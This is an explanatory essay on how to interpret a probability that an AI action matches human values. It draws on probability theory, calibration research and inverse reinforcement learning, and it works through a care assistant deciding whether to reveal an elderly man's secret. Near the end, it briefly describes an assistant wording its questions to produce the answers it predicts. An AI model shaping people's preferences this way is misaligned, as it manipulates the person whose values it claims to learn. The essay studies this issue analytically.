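# What a probability that an AI action matches human values refers to

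## What does it take for "this action matches human values" to have a probability?

Value alignment is the branch of AI safety research on making AI systems act in line with what people value. Nobody has a complete and agreed statement of what that is, so some researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, hold that AI systems should treat human values as uncertain. A system built on that idea might estimate the probability that an action matches human values, then use the estimate to decide whether to act, hold back or ask a person. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026), for instance, includes a "probability of misalignment" among the measures for judging how an AI system makes decisions.

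Probability theory constrains how these numbers relate to each other, but not what they measure. A reported 0.7 could reflect ignorance of what people want, disagreement among them, vagueness in a value term, or doubt about what is morally right. A single kind of probability may not be able to measure all of these.

### A secret and a number

An AI assistant cares for an elderly man at home. He has stopped taking his blood-pressure pills, and his family does not know. One evening he tells the assistant and asks it not to tell anyone. It answers, "I understand." Some days later, the assistant considers whether to tell his daughter and reports a probability of 0.7 that telling her matches human values.

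The setting is a familiar one in robot ethics. Robohub's *Survey* (2016) asked readers what a care robot may do when Annie, an elderly woman living at home, refuses her medication. The request for secrecy and the assistant's ambiguous reply make the man's case harder than Annie's, and someone who sees the 0.7 on a screen could take it in at least five ways:

- The assistant is 70 percent confident that the man himself would endorse its telling his daughter, if he thought the matter over calmly and with the facts in front of him.
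- Of the people in some group, 70 percent approve of telling her.
- "I understand" is a borderline promise. "I promise" would have bound the assistant to silence and "I can't promise that" would not, and the number marks how far its actual words fall short of a promise.
- It is unsettled whether the man "confided" in anyone. The word grew up around secrets that people tell to people. If it does not stretch to telling something to a machine, then passing the information on betrays no confidence.
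- The assistant is 70 percent confident that the man's welfare morally outweighs his wish for secrecy.

These can come apart completely. Seventy percent of the public might approve of telling the daughter while the man, who has thought about little else for months, would never endorse it. They also respond to different information. A long talk with the man bears on what he would endorse and hardly at all on what the public thinks. A recording of the evening would establish exactly which words the assistant used, and two people could listen to it together and still disagree about whether those words made a promise. (Philosophers dispute whether borderline cases of this kind have a hidden right answer.)

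### What a probability is

A probability is assigned either to a proposition or to an event. A proposition is the content of a statement, and on the classical view it is either true or false. An event is a set of ways things could turn out. The mathematics is the same for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the standard rules, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. In their simplest form, there are three: no probability is below 0; whatever is certain has probability 1; and if A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

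The familiar rules follow from these. A and not-A exclude each other and one of them must hold, so P(not A) = 1 − P(A). An assistant that gives 0.7 to "he would endorse my telling her" must give 0.3 to "he would not". A is true either with B or without it, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts. The conditional probability P(B given A) is the probability of B supposing that A is true, and P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If the assistant gives 0.7 to his endorsing the disclosure, and 0.5 to his taking his pills again supposing that he does endorse it, it must give 0.35 to his doing both.

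The word "probability" can refer to several different things. One is a frequency, the proportion of cases in a stated group that have some feature. The share of people who approve of telling the daughter is a frequency. Another is a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition, which can concern a single case. If someone tosses a coin exactly once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair the coin is, but you can reasonably be 50 percent confident of heads beforehand. The man is also a single case. Frequencies should often guide credences. If all you know about someone is that he belongs to a group in which 70 percent like tea, 0.7 is a sensible credence that he likes tea. But that credence is about him, so it should change if he grimaces when offered tea, even though the frequency in the group stays the same.

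Research on AI and morality often measures the moral judgments of both models and people as frequencies. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 language models several hundred moral dilemmas, 60 times each, and recorded how often each model chose to break the moral rule at stake. For 20 of the dilemmas, they compared these frequencies with the choices of 132 people. They classed any human share above 0.6 as a preference for breaking the rule, so a share of 0.7 would count as a yes. A credence of 0.7 that one particular man would want his secret told is different from a yes, because it leaves a 30 percent chance of doing something to him that he would reject.

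### Why credences should obey the rules

Frequencies obey the rules of probability by arithmetic, because the share of people who approve and the share who don't must total 100%. Nothing forces a person's degrees of belief to add up this way, and psychologists have found that they often don't. So the claim that they *should* needs an argument, and the best-known one, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about betting.

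A credence can be treated as a price. Someone with credence 0.7 in a proposition regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. Suppose she has credence 0.7 that the man would endorse the disclosure and 0.4 that he would not. She then considers $1.10 a fair price for the two tickets together, but exactly one of them pays, so if she buys both she loses 10 cents whatever the man thinks. If her credences had added up to 0.9, a bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her for 90 cents and collected the dollar. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how a bookmaker can construct one against any prices that break the rules. It also gives the converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees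 a loss against prices that obey the rules.

This argument is weak as practical advice. She can decline to bet, or never meet a clever bookmaker, and the same faulty prices would guarantee her a *gain* if someone took the other side. The argument is better at showing what is wrong with her prices. She prices the same thing differently depending on how it is offered, which Ramsey thought absurd in itself.

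The philosopher James Joyce developed another argument, which doesn't involve money, from a theorem of de Finetti's. It measures how far credences are from the truth by adding the squared gaps between them and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). For credences of 0.7 and 0.4, the total is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 if the disclosure would be endorsed and 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85 if it would not. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35, which obey the rules, are closer to the truth in both cases, with totals of 0.245 and 0.845. Joyce showed that for any credences that break the rules, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth in every case.

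The Dutch book argument assumes that somebody settles the bets, and the argument about distance from the truth assumes that there is a truth. We can at least imagine how a bet on what the man would endorse might be settled. It is much harder to imagine what would settle a bet on whether "I understand" was a promise, when everybody already knows every word that he and the assistant exchanged.

### Calibration and scoring

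Credences can obey the rules of probability and still be inaccurate. For example, someone can have coherent credences and be certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 percent tomorrow. To judge how good credences are, we have to compare them with what happens.

Calibration is one such comparison. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the claims to which she gives probability 0.7 turn out true, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so no single outcome can refute a forecast of 0.7. The Brier score can be applied to a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the claim proves true and 0.49 if it proves false. If your credence is *p* and you report *q*, your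 expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so you should expect a worse score if you report anything other than your credence.

Current language models are neither perfectly calibrated nor fully coherent. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested coherence. They asked fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how likely it was that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, and then computed the largest profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against the answers. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but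 gave the combined range 0.8167. Across the models, the guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 percent to about 20 percent of the amount staked. Adding the irrelevant remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the question made the most coherent model significantly less coherent. Asking that model about all the ranges at once removed nearly all of its incoherence.

Good calibration does not guarantee coherence either. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models that looked well calibrated gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31 percent of the time.

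It is also unclear whether a model's number is a credence at all. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three ways researchers get such numbers. They ask the model how confident it is, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability the model gives to "True" as the next word. These methods could give three different figures for the home-care assistant. The count measures how often the model gives an answer, and *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model's built-in probabilities concern the next piece of text, not how strongly it believes anything. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions, about its own results, that even a figure the model states outright may be learned rhetoric. Keeling and Street think it plausible that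 language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Even without settling this, a person who relies on the 0.7 can ask what it would have to be about to deserve that reliance.

Measuring calibration requires an answer key, which is a problem when the question is about values. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines calibration as the match between confidence and correctness, which presupposes that some answers are correct. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated grading in education, shows how an unreliable key can worsen a model's calibration score. When the human annotators agreed unanimously, the stated confidence of one model, Claude Haiku, typically differed from its accuracy by about 5 percentage points. When they split two to one and the majority's verdict was treated as correct, the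 gap was about 21 points. The study concludes that the model's uncertainty on the split cases was partly appropriate.

### Obeying the rules without a subject

A number can satisfy Kolmogorov's rules without being a probability. Suppose that the compartments for Monday to Thursday hold 70 percent of the weight of the pills in the man's weekly box. Shares of weight satisfy all the rules, as do shares of length, area or volume, because they are never negative, the whole counts as 1, and the shares of separate parts add up. But nobody thinks that the box has a 0.7 probability of anything. Proportions of a group can mislead in the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a group consists of the entry's author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Half of the group is under seven feet tall, but it would be strange to conclude that the author has a probability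 of one half of being under seven feet.

The numbers in those cases at least measure something, but a system's numbers can be consistent even when they measure nothing. Suppose "florbish" has no meaning, and a system reports 0.7 for "telling the daughter is florbish" and 0.3 for "telling the daughter is not florbish". The two add up to 1. If the system's numbers for conjunctions are consistent too, no set of bets at those odds would guarantee it a loss. Andrews and Sarkar's method uses only the logical relations between claims and needs no outcomes, which is useful when the outcomes are years away, and they applied it to stock returns up to ten years out. But a system could also pass that check on claims about human values, or about florbishness, even if there were nothing for its numbers to be right or wrong about.

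### Three tests, and a stroke

Any reading of the 0.7 therefore has to face three tests:

1. Is there something true or false for the number to be about?
2. Must such numbers obey the rules of probability?
3. Could evidence change the number, or score it?

The second and third tests resemble criteria from the philosophy of probability. Wesley Salmon proposed in 1966 that an interpretation of probability should satisfy the rules of probability, allow people to find out what the probabilities are, and make them useful as a guide to life. Philosophers have spent less effort on what probabilities attach to, and most discussions simply assume a set of propositions or events. That assumption is harmless for stocks and dice, but much depends on it for "matches human values", so the first test has to check it separately.

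The claim that the man will have a stroke within the next twelve months is a plain factual claim that passes the test. Suppose the assistant gives it a probability of 0.04. It will turn out true or false. Someone may have to decide in advance whether an attack counts if its symptoms vanish within an hour, but a doctor can define that in a sentence, and everyone can then apply the definition.

The rules of probability also apply. If the assistant gives 0.04 to a stroke, it must give 0.96 to no stroke and no more than 0.04 to a stroke that puts him in hospital. The betting argument applies fully here, because a bet on the stroke can be settled in a year's time.

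A high blood-pressure reading tomorrow should raise the probability, and news that he has started taking the pills again should lower it. After a year, the forecast scores 0.0016 if he has had no stroke and 0.9216 if he has. One result is little evidence of whether 0.04 was a good figure, but if it was, about 4 in every 100 patients who received it should have had a stroke, measured over thousands of patients.

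Even here, it is hard to say which credence is right. The man belongs to several groups at once, including men of his age, men of his age with untreated high blood pressure, and non-smokers, and each group has strokes at a different rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The proposition is still well defined, so two doctors who start from different groups and arrive at 0.03 and 0.06 are disagreeing about the same thing, and they know what evidence would bear on it.

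### What the phrase leaves open

The stroke claim needed one small stipulation. "Telling his daughter matches human values" needs at least four, and they are not small.

It has to be clear whose values are meant. They could be the man's, his daughter's, those of patients in his position, or the public's. *Human* values suggests everyone's, but the secret is his, and people differ considerably over such secrets. *What should a robot disclose about me?*, a study of what people want a social robot to reveal about its owner, found that individual preferences had a strong influence and that no single policy, including saying nothing, suited every situation. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, a study of adults without siblings who look after their parents from afar, some valued the information that monitoring devices would send them, while others thought it an intrusion. One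 imagined a parent saying, "You are my child, not my doctor." If the relevant values are a group's, the answer also depends on how the question is worded. In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose breaking a rule when the story involved someone close to them instead of a stranger.

The man's values on the evening he spoke may also differ from his values after a bad night or a year later. He may wish that someone had told his daughter if he has a stroke and recovers, but resent the disclosure for the rest of his life if he never has one. An assistant that counts his later values therefore has to specify which later values it means.

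It also matters whether his stated or his reflective values count. He said to tell nobody, so if his stated wishes settle the matter, the probability that telling her matches them is close to 0. A figure as high as 0.7 makes sense, as a claim about him, only if it concerns what he would want after reflection. But he could reflect for an hour or a month, alone or with a doctor, with or without a table of stroke risks, and he might reach different conclusions.

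The last gap is the word "matches", which could mean that an action is the best one available, that it is acceptable, or merely that it is better than silence. The choice of meaning can reverse a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it without curing it, or with B or C. One of these two is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and she cannot tell which is which. The probability that A is the best drug is 0, while for B and for C it is 0.5, yet she should obviously prescribe A. If a perfect cure is worth +100, relief +90 and death −100, A has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have an expected value of 0. The assistant may well have an option like drug A, such as urging the man to talk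 to his daughter himself. If "matches" means "is the best thing to do, given all the facts", that option could have a very low probability of matching and still be the one the assistant should choose.

With every gap filled, the claim might be "If the man spent a week thinking it over, knowing his own risk of a stroke, he would prefer the assistant to tell his daughter this Tuesday rather than keep quiet." This is narrower than "matches human values", and it seems much more like something a person could be 70 percent sure of. It still has a truth value only if there is a fact about what he would prefer after that week of thinking.

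## If the number stands for ignorance of what people value, what is the unknown fact?

On the simplest interpretation of the assistant's 0.7, the man has definite values, the assistant has incomplete evidence about them, and the number measures how strongly that evidence supports the action matching his values. The unknown fact is then what he would prefer after his week of thinking, and the assistant doesn't know it, just as someone might not know the contents of a sealed letter. AI researchers have built a family of mathematical models on this idea.

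### Values as a hidden reward function

The models represent what a person wants by a reward function, which gives each action or outcome a number for how good it is. Usually a programmer writes it, and the machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. Writing one for chess is easy, because a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is unclear what reward function to write.

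Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from a record of what someone did and looks for a reward function that would make those actions the best available, or nearly the best. The largest real application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

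*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) adapted the method to value alignment. A robot that watches people make coffee, for example, shouldn't adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. In the paper's model, a human and a robot play a game in which both are rewarded by the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. The robot starts with a probability distribution over a parameter, θ, that fixes the reward function, and updates the distribution as it watches the human act. The paper proves that the pair can always play optimally even if the robot bases its actions only on the current state of the world and its beliefs about θ. Researchers now call such models assistance games.

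In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that began with no idea about θ, and assumes the human is acting as if working alone, will conclude only that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1. It will then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human does better by making one of each, which signals to the robot that the two are about equally valuable. So what an action reveals about a person's values depends on why the person did it.

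Even an explicit instruction is only evidence in these models. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt. She never thinks about lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally drives into the lava. The paper's robot treats the function as an observation about what Alice wants, made with particular surroundings in mind. Those surroundings contained no lava, so a function that penalised lava would have worked just as well there. Alice's function therefore doesn't show that she is indifferent to lava, and a cautious robot goes around it.

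"Don't tell anyone" can be read the same way. If the man was thinking about nagging and gossip when he said it, and not about a stroke, his words are strong evidence of what he wants on ordinary days and weaker evidence of what he wants when he is in medical danger. So an assistant could assign a probability of 0.7 to his endorsing a disclosure he had expressly forbidden.

### One choice, one update

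Suppose the assistant considers only two candidate reward functions, "health first" and "privacy first". The man would endorse the assistant telling his daughter if "health first" is correct, but not if "privacy first" is. The assistant first gives each a probability of 0.5. It then learns that last spring his clinic asked whether to send his daughter copies of his test results, and he ticked "yes". Under "health first", ticking "yes" is worth 1 to him and ticking "no" is worth 0. Under "privacy first", the values are reversed.

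To learn anything from the tick, the assistant needs a model of how his values lead to his choices. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). As *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains, β controls how consistently a person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and at a very high β he almost never errs. With β = 0.85:

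- P(yes given health first) = e^0.85 / (e^0.85 + 1) = 2.34 / 3.34 = 0.70
- P(yes given privacy first) = 1 / 3.34 = 0.30

Bayes' rule then gives

P(health first given yes) = (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.70.

A second, similar "yes" would raise the figure to about 0.85, and a "no" would take it back to 0.5.

The man supplied only the tick. Whoever built the assistant chose the starting probability and β, and both strongly affect the result. With β = 3, the same tick gives 0.95. With β = 0.85 but a starting probability of 0.2 for "health first", it gives 0.37. Data on more of his choices will usually outweigh a poor starting probability, but will do much less to correct a poor model of how he chooses.

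### The coin in the sealed box

Suppose now that the assistant could never learn anything more about him. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that uncertainty about a utility function (here, a reward function) functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. In its example of uncertainty that meets this condition, an agent values cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if it was the other way around, so the agent has a reason to study history.

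The entry next describes a case where someone flips a fair quantum coin inside a sealed box, and explosives then destroy the box. The true utility function is U₁ if the coin landed heads and U₂ if it landed tails. An agent that thinks it can never find out which will behave from then on as if it had a fixed and certain utility function, 0.5·U₁ + 0.5·U₂. It ranks actions by expected utility, which for every action is that average. Since no evidence can ever shift the two weights, it uses the same average for every later decision.

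Suppose the assistant's silence is worth 0 either way, while telling the daughter is worth +10 if "health first" is correct and −20 if "privacy first" is. If the probability is 0.7 for "health first" and 0.3 for "privacy first", telling her has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. An assistant that expects to learn nothing more will tell her, and it has no more reason to ask him first than an assistant certain that telling is worth +1.

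The coin did land one way or the other, so 0.5 is a perfectly good probability that it landed heads, but the agent has no prospect of getting evidence about it. In the man's case, the assistant could get evidence by giving him the figures on strokes, waiting a week and asking him. But he might have a stroke on the Monday, and then the week of calm thought would never happen. An observation can be conceivable even if nobody will make it, and an assistant that is sure nobody will make it is in the same position as the agent with the coin.

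### Any values fit any behaviour

A worse problem remains even if the assistant can observe everything the man does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, *p*, which turns the person's values into behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. An observer sees only the output, *p*(R), which is the person's policy, meaning what he would do in every possible situation. They prove that even an observer who knows the whole policy perfectly can't rule out any reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed policy.

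The man might value secrecy and act sensibly to protect it. He might value openness and reliably do the opposite of what would serve it. Or he might care about neither and act from habit. With suitable planners, all three accounts predict everything he will say or do, including his answers to every question the assistant could ask.

The worked update avoided this only because it assumed a positive β. A β of −0.85 would describe someone who tends to pick what he values *less*, and the tick would then lower the probability of "health first" to 0.30. If the assistant thought 0.85 and −0.85 equally likely, "yes" would have a probability of 0.5 under both candidates, and the tick would not change the probability of "health first".

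We can't determine whether he would want his daughter told by preferring the simplest account of him, even if a man who constantly defeats his own purposes seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Assuming a reasonable programming language, they prove that the man's values and their exact opposite are about equally simple, because reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back takes only a little extra code. Under the same assumption, some absurd accounts are among the simplest of all, such as one in which he values nothing and simply behaves as he does. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that a sensible account must be longer because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects him. Even a single bias takes a lot of specifying.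 For example, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

He may still have real values. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and be judging the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and be judging from his confident manner that his hand is even better. She calls in both cases, but the computation behind the call differs, and someone who could read it might learn what she wants. They would first have to know what each part of the computation stands for, which is hard in a program and much harder in a brain.

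### What it costs to get an answer

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI system also needs some normative assumptions, and each has a drawback.

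Boltzmann rationality is the easiest to use, but it treats errors as random, so an assistant that uses it mistakes a systematic error for a preference. Suppose the man wants to take his pills but has a poor memory and forgets them ten evenings in a row. With β = 0.85 and the same rewards of 1 and 0, each missed evening multiplies the assistant's odds that he wants to take them by 0.43. If the assistant started at a probability of 0.5, it ends at about 0.0002, even though he wanted to take them all along.

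Researchers can instead build particular failings into the planner, such as short-sightedness or a weakness for immediate rewards, and infer these together with the preferences. An assistant whose model allowed for forgetting could then look for signs of it, for example by checking whether he takes the pills when something reminds him. This only works for failings that somebody has anticipated. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates, for each of the standard models, how far a person's behaviour can depart from the model before the inferences go wrong. It also cautions that a simple model can't fully capture how human preferences relate to behaviour.

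Limited attention is one failing that is easy to miss. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a person may pick each of two options about equally often because they are close in value ("hard because close") or because the difference between them is large but difficult to see ("hard because hidden"). In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are η + β × (difference in value), where β measures attention and η measures any default leaning, such as a habit of ticking "yes". If both β and η can vary freely, any values fit any pattern of choices, and Xing shows that neither a Bayesian prior nor more data of the same kind fixes this. The man's tick has this weakness if the clinic's form never mentioned strokes.

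Experiments can help. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds that a biased person and an unbiased person in a suitably rescaled environment look the same to someone who only watches, and it proposes intervening to tell them apart. The assistant could show the man the stroke figures and see whether his answers change. Such experiments can work only when somebody has first narrowed down the biases he might have, because Armstrong and Mindermann's policy already includes his response to every experiment.

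The main assumption behind the claim about the man is that he judges better after a calm week than he did that evening. I suspect most people would accept this, though someone who thinks a person's first reaction is the authentic one in matters of privacy would not. Two design teams could agree about everything he has ever said and still report probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, because they disagree about which of his statements were mistakes.

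### Which preference is the unknown one?

What the man says he wants, what his choices suggest he wants and what he would want on reflection can all be different, so the reward function may not be the single hidden thing assumed so far. He said to tell nobody, but his tick on the clinic's form suggests he is content for his daughter to know about his health. On reflection, he might want her told about the pills but not about how long he had gone without them.

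Economists have inferred preferences from choices since Paul Samuelson's work on "revealed preference". This is often a good approximation, but as Armstrong and Mindermann observe, someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. His stated wishes would put the figure close to 0, so the 0.7 must refer to his reflective preferences.

This is a problem for assistance games, in which the human already knows θ. The man doesn't know what he would conclude after a week of thinking. He has much better evidence about it than the assistant does, but he is also forecasting and could be wrong. The assistant therefore has to treat his answer this evening as one more observation and interpret it with a model of how well people predict their own conclusions.

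His preferences may also change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated θ as fixed, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets it differ from one round to the next.

### He may have no preference between the two

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. Assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin believed, then no single function ranks all of the person's options, and the AI system is trying to estimate something that does not exist.

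Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, have worked out what happens when an AI system assumes a single function anyway. They give the person two utility functions. The man might have one for safety and one for independence, and telling his daughter might be better on one and worse on the other. If nothing about him determines how much of one is worth how much of the other, he prefers neither telling her nor silence, but he isn't indifferent either. Any small advantage would sway an indifferent man. Even if telling her became slightly better for both his safety and his independence, this man might still be unable to choose between that and silence.

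He will still answer if pressed. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, he settles on a weight each time, and the weight varies. Suppose telling her is 2 points better than silence for safety and 3 points worse for independence. With weight *w* on safety, the overall difference is 2*w* − 3(1 − *w*) = 5*w* − 3, so he answers "tell her" whenever *w* is above 0.6. If his weights average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.1, he will answer "tell her" about 69 percent of the time.

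An assistant that assumes a single reward function will infer that this man prefers telling her and sometimes makes a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove the general result that a fully rational person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will appear to the machine to have one utility function and make random errors. This misinterpretation matters in their version of the assistance game, because a robot that has no uncertainty about her utility and models her as making such errors never leaves the decision to her. The result no longer holds if she is allowed to answer that she can't compare the options.

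Their solution keeps probability but changes what the probability is about. The person may answer "neither", and the machine uses ordinary Bayesian methods to learn several utility functions instead of one. In a simulation with 100 choices, this recovered two hidden utility functions, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same. The home-care assistant could then assign 0.5 to "he prefers telling her", 0.1 to "he prefers silence" and 0.4 to "he has no preference". If it had to divide the 0.4 equally between the other two, it would report 0.7 and 0.3, and someone reading the 0.7 could not know there was a large chance that he had no preference.

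### Preferences that begin with the question

A preference may also form only when somebody asks about it. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers were often only weakly related. Many people apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this in data used to train chatbots on human ratings. In one dataset, PRISM, they compared the scores that the same person gave to nearly identical items, and in about 20 percent of the pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. They then examined 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They classed 25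 as answers with no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They chose these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions are weak evidence about ratings in general.

Unlike someone rating a greeting, the man has thought about his secret for months. But he may never have considered whether a machine should pass it on, and he might put an answer together from whatever the question brings to mind. He could well answer "Would you want her to have the chance to help?" and "May I break your confidence?" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues include among the marks of a genuine preference that it stays stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does and fits with the person's related attitudes. The assistant could check for all of these, given time. If he said "tell her" in 70 percent of contexts, they would count that as a weak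 but measurable preference. The 0.7 would then be a frequency across contexts, which could be known exactly, rather than a degree of belief about one hidden answer.

The assistant also chooses how to word the question. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction helps construct people's preferences, so an AI system partly produces the signal it is supposed to learn from. An assistant that predicts a "yes" can then choose the wording most likely to get one. Its forecasts would be accurate, but their accuracy would be evidence of its influence over the person rather than its knowledge of their values.

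### Putting the tests to this reading

The first test is whether the 0.7 refers to something that is true or false. It does if the man has a settled disposition that his week of thinking would bring out. If the result would instead depend on whom he happened to talk to on the Wednesday, "what he would prefer after a week" has no single answer until somebody describes the week in more detail. The assistant can always make a narrower claim, such as "If I ask him next Monday in these exact words, he will say yes." That will be plainly true or false once it asks, but it is about his answer, and the family cares about his values.

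On the second test, the number must obey the rules of probability when the claim is definite, because a bet on it could be settled. The only easy mistake is to misread the negation. If the assistant gives 0.5 to "he prefers telling her", it must also give 0.5 to "he does not prefer telling her". That second claim includes the possibility that he has no preference, so its probability is not the probability that he prefers silence.

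The third test is harder because patients' answers can only be used to check the assistant's forecasts of what they say. Evidence can change the number, as the tick did, and we can score it against next Monday's answer. With answers from thousands of patients, we could also measure how well calibrated the assistant is. But suppose most elderly patients tell an assistant whatever will least burden their children. The assistant could then be perfectly calibrated about their answers and badly wrong about what they want, and no score computed from the answers would reveal the error.

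## Can disagreement among people be expressed as a probability?

The assistant's 0.7 might describe other people's opinions of the case rather than anything about the man himself. Suppose researchers describe the case to 1,000 adults, and 700 of them approve of telling the daughter. Someone could report this result in three ways:

- Seventy percent of the group approve of telling her.
- A person drawn at random from the group approves with probability 0.7.
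- Telling her is acceptable with probability 0.7.

If K of N people in a group approve of an action, and each person is equally likely to be selected, the probability of selecting someone who approves is K/N, the same as the share who approve. If some people are more likely to be selected than others, the two can differ. Suppose seven people in a group of ten approve, but a telephone survey is twice as likely to reach each of the other three as each of the seven. The share who approve is 70 percent, but the probability that the next person reached approves is 7/13, or about 0.54.

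AI researchers routinely treat shares as probabilities in this sense. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define the preference for one response over another as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it. (An annotator is someone who compares or rates a model's outputs.)

As the share of people who approve, 0.7 does well on the three tests. There is a fact about how many members of the group approve, and a larger survey can correct a poor estimate of it. Shares also obey the rules of probability if every member has complete and consistent opinions, but people are often inconsistent. For example, 70 percent might approve of an act described as "letting his daughter know" and only 50 percent of the same act described as "breaking his confidence". Someone with coherent credences would give the same probability under two descriptions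 they know to be equivalent.

The claim that telling her is *acceptable* with probability 0.7 is about the act, and it does not follow from the survey.

### From approval to acceptability

To get from approval to acceptability, we need a premise that connects them. The obvious candidates don't give 0.7.

One view is that an act is acceptable if most people in the group approve of it. The survey then shows that telling her is acceptable, so the probability is 1. Another view is that an act can only be acceptable *to* someone. Telling her is then acceptable to 700 people and unacceptable to 300, and there is no further question to which a probability could apply.

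A third candidate treats each person's judgment as evidence about a moral fact. Suppose each person judges such cases correctly 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Each approval multiplies the odds that the act is acceptable by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each disapproval divides them by 1.5. If we start from even odds and seven people out of ten approve, the odds become 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.84. If 70 out of 100 approve, the odds become 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million to 1. The share who approve is 70 percent in both cases, but the odds depend on how many more people approve than disapprove, which is 4 in the small group and 40 in the large one.

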